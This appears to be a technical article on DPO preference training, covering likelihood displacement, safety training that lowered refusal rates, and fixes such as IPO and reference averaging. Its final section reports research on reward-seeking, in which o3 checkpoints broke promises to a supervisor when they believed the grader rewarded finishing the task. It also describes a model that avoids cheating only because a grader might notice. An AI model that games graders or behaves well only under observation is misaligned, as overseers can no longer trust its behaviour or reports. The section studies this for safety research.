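In RLHF, over-optimisation happens because training shifts the policy towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. DPO computes its implicit reward from the policy's own probabilities, so scoring a response too highly already means producing it too often. The preference pairs don't rule out such errors. Many policies fit the pairs equally well, and some of them give high probability to responses that appear nowhere in the data, as in the three-response counterexample of Xu and colleagues.

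Rafailov and colleagues showed this in a small network that chose among three actions at each step. They used SFT to train it on the preferred sequence, then trained it on a single preference pair. With each of the three losses, both sequences in the pair became less likely, and sequences outside the data gained substantial probability.

### How a preferred response becomes less likely

DPO can make preferred responses less likely even as its loss falls as intended. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It can happen because DPO's loss depends on the difference between two log ratios. If the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor than the preferred one's, the loss improves even though both probabilities have fallen.

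In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose the only label is "C beats A" and β = 1. These two policies have exactly the same loss:

| Policy | A | B | C | Loss on "C beats A" | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.70 |
| C gains | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.182 | 1.25 |
| B gains | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.182 | 1.05 |

In the last row, the probability of C, the preferred response, has halved. A has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, so C has still become more likely relative to A. The lost probability has gone to B, which has no label.

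The average reward still rises here because B is better than A. If B were a harmful response with a reward of −1, the average would have fallen from 0.10 to −0.65. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

It is normal for preferred responses to lose some likelihood during DPO. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on these responses first, which makes them unusually likely, so almost any later change to the policy lowers their average log-probability. In the summarisation experiments, win rates improved at first as the preferred responses became less likely, and declined only later.

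To see where the probability goes, Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to one prompt and one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Some of the answers that gained |
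|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "Yes", "Yeah" |

The change in the first row is harmless because the meaning stays the same. In the other rows, the preferred and rejected answers have similar meanings, and answers with the opposite meaning gained probability.

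The cause is how a language model scores tokens. Its last layer stores a vector for each token, and a token's score is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal representation of the text so far. A DPO step moves this representation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This also raises the score of every other token whose vector points in that direction.

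In a one-dimensional example, the vectors are positions on a scale from negative to positive, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, so training on "No beats Never" pushes the representation in the positive direction. A step of size 1 changes the score of "Never" by −2, of "No" by −1 and of "Yes" by +1. If their probabilities started at 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, they would become 0.01, 0.53 and 0.46. The ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen, as intended, but "No" has become less likely and "Yes" has gained the probability that both lost.

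For longer responses, the theory predicts more displacement when the model's internal representations of the two responses are similar. Razin and colleagues turn this into a score for each pair:

CHES = H_preferred · H_rejected − H_preferred · H_preferred

The CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity) score compares two responses using the sum of the model's internal representations over each response's tokens. A higher score means a more similar pair. Researchers tested the score by running DPO on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback with different levels of similarity. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell. In the groups with low scores, the preferred responses became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict whether preferred responses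 would become less likely.

### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

The same researchers then showed that displacement can undo safety training. They took two already trained assistants, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, and tried to make them refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. The researchers marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a small reward model to choose when both responses were of the same type. They trained each assistant with DPO on its own pairs.

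On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The falls on unseen prompts were similar. A competing goal can't explain this, because the training data rewarded only refusing.

The starting models were already fairly safe, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. Like "No" and "Never", the two refusals are similar, and reducing the probability of both can shift probability to the opposite kind of answer. Refusal rates fell both when the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals and when they trained only on pairs of non-refusals.

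The experiment covers two fairly small models and one type of request. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has generally worked well for following instructions, so displacement may often be benign there. It is more of a concern in safety training, where the opposite of a good response is a harmful one.

### What helps

With a single label per pair, DPO's loss always falls as the gap in implicit reward widens, however large β is. IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, sets a target gap of 1 in the form given above and penalises the policy for exceeding it. In the A, B, C table, where the gap between C and A is 1.61, DPO would keep widening the gap, while IPO would narrow it towards 1.

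In the summarisation experiments, IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO at the same β and was less prone to over-optimisation. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or none. But IPO doesn't control which responses gain probability. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.092, 0.808 and 0.10 has a gap of 1 and an IPO loss of zero, although C's probability has halved. Razin and colleagues also found displacement with IPO.

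**An added likelihood term.** Since DPO's loss ignores the absolute probability of the preferred response, developers can add SFT's loss for that response:

loss = DPO loss − λ log π(preferred|x)

SLiC-HF and ORPO already include terms of this kind. In the example, any positive λ makes the policy in which C gains better than the one in which B gains. But unless λ is above 0.74, the policy in which B gains still has a lower total loss than the starting policy, so the loss could still fall while C became less likely. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals.

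**Filtering similar pairs.** Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more lowered refusal rates. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models also avoided the problem.

In Xu and colleagues' safety experiments, filtering out similar pairs made DPO's policy safer but in the end much less helpful, because such pairs often contain the finer distinctions.

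Training on responses the policy itself would write isn't enough to keep refusals from falling. The pairs in the refusal experiment came from the model, but the researchers sampled them once, before training, and never replaced them. Had they sampled again after refusals began to fall, more of the new pairs would have set a refusal against a harmful answer, and training on those would have pushed the policy back towards refusing. Online DPO samples new pairs throughout training. Its lead over offline DPO in the earlier experiments is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, and some online runs were themselves unstable.

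### Repeated rounds of DPO

Iterative DPO collects new responses after each round, but it often makes the latest policy the new reference model as well. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested how this combination copes with wrong labels. They ran three rounds on Llama 3.2 3B with Anthropic's helpfulness data. After each round, the policy answered the training prompts again and a 13-billion-parameter reward model ranked the answers. The researchers then swapped a fixed share of the labels at random. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 nano preferred the policy's responses to the SFT model's:

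| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

Without added noise, the policy improved in every round, so repeated DPO does not inevitably make it worse within three rounds. With 10% or 30% of labels swapped, the third round undid some or nearly all of the second round's gain. The bottom two rows are weaker evidence about stability, because the policy has nothing to learn when half the labels are wrong and learns to prefer worse answers when 70% are wrong.

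The fall from 61.5% to 59.7% is small for a test set of about 1,000 prompts, where the error from chance alone is roughly 1.5 points. It is more convincing because, at the same noise level, the win rate on UltraFeedback prompts, which the policy had not trained on, fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, and the reward model's average score also fell.

Fu and Xue attribute the decline to errors that accumulate when each flawed policy becomes the next reference model. Updating the reference model also weakens the KL constraint, as it did in Xu and colleagues' PPO experiments, so the policy can more easily exploit errors in the labels.

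Their remedy is to build each new reference model by averaging the parameters of the policies from all the rounds so far. With 10% of labels swapped, this raised the third-round win rate from 59.7% to 63.7%, or to 68.4% with learned weights for each policy. The weighted version also raised the win rate with no labels swapped, from 63.9% to 70.8%, so it does more than protect against noise. The results come from one small model, and the method has not been tested over a long series of rounds.

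### Learning what the grader wants

A policy can over-optimise a reward just by producing more of what scores well, without representing where the reward comes from. Research from 2026 examines a further possibility, reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and acts on that. The grader is whatever scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or a verifier.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through behaviour its developers didn't intend. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026), a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but doesn't, because a grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward without hacking it. It behaves exactly like a model with no inclination to cheat, so its motive is hard to detect.

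In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a test for reward-seeking. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents, one set per copy, that gave opposite descriptions of what the grader rewards. If the copies then behave differently, the model's beliefs about the grader must be influencing its behaviour.

They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor something and could finish the work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

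| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader. The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 points in favour of the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's supposed style preferences tended to grow during training, while the influence of other authorities changed comparatively little.

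The effect may not appear in every model. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports no such effect when the same test was tried on Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning stage. Olmo 3 has a different training recipe from o3, so the result limits how far the o3 finding generalises but does not contradict it.

One hypothesis is that varied training tasks favour reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards can help on almost any task, while a habit suited to only one task helps only there. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently diverse training makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

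This work is about reinforcement learning, and the experiments of Højmark and colleagues compare stages of training rather than PPO with DPO, so they don't show that DPO would avoid the problem. Offline DPO never scores the policy's own attempts during training, so the policy would gain nothing by correctly predicting what a grader would score highly. It could still learn to reason about the grader if the preferred responses in its dataset contained such reasoning. Online DPO does score the policy's attempts, so if reward-seeking comes from grading, switching from PPO's loss to DPO's would not remove the incentive.
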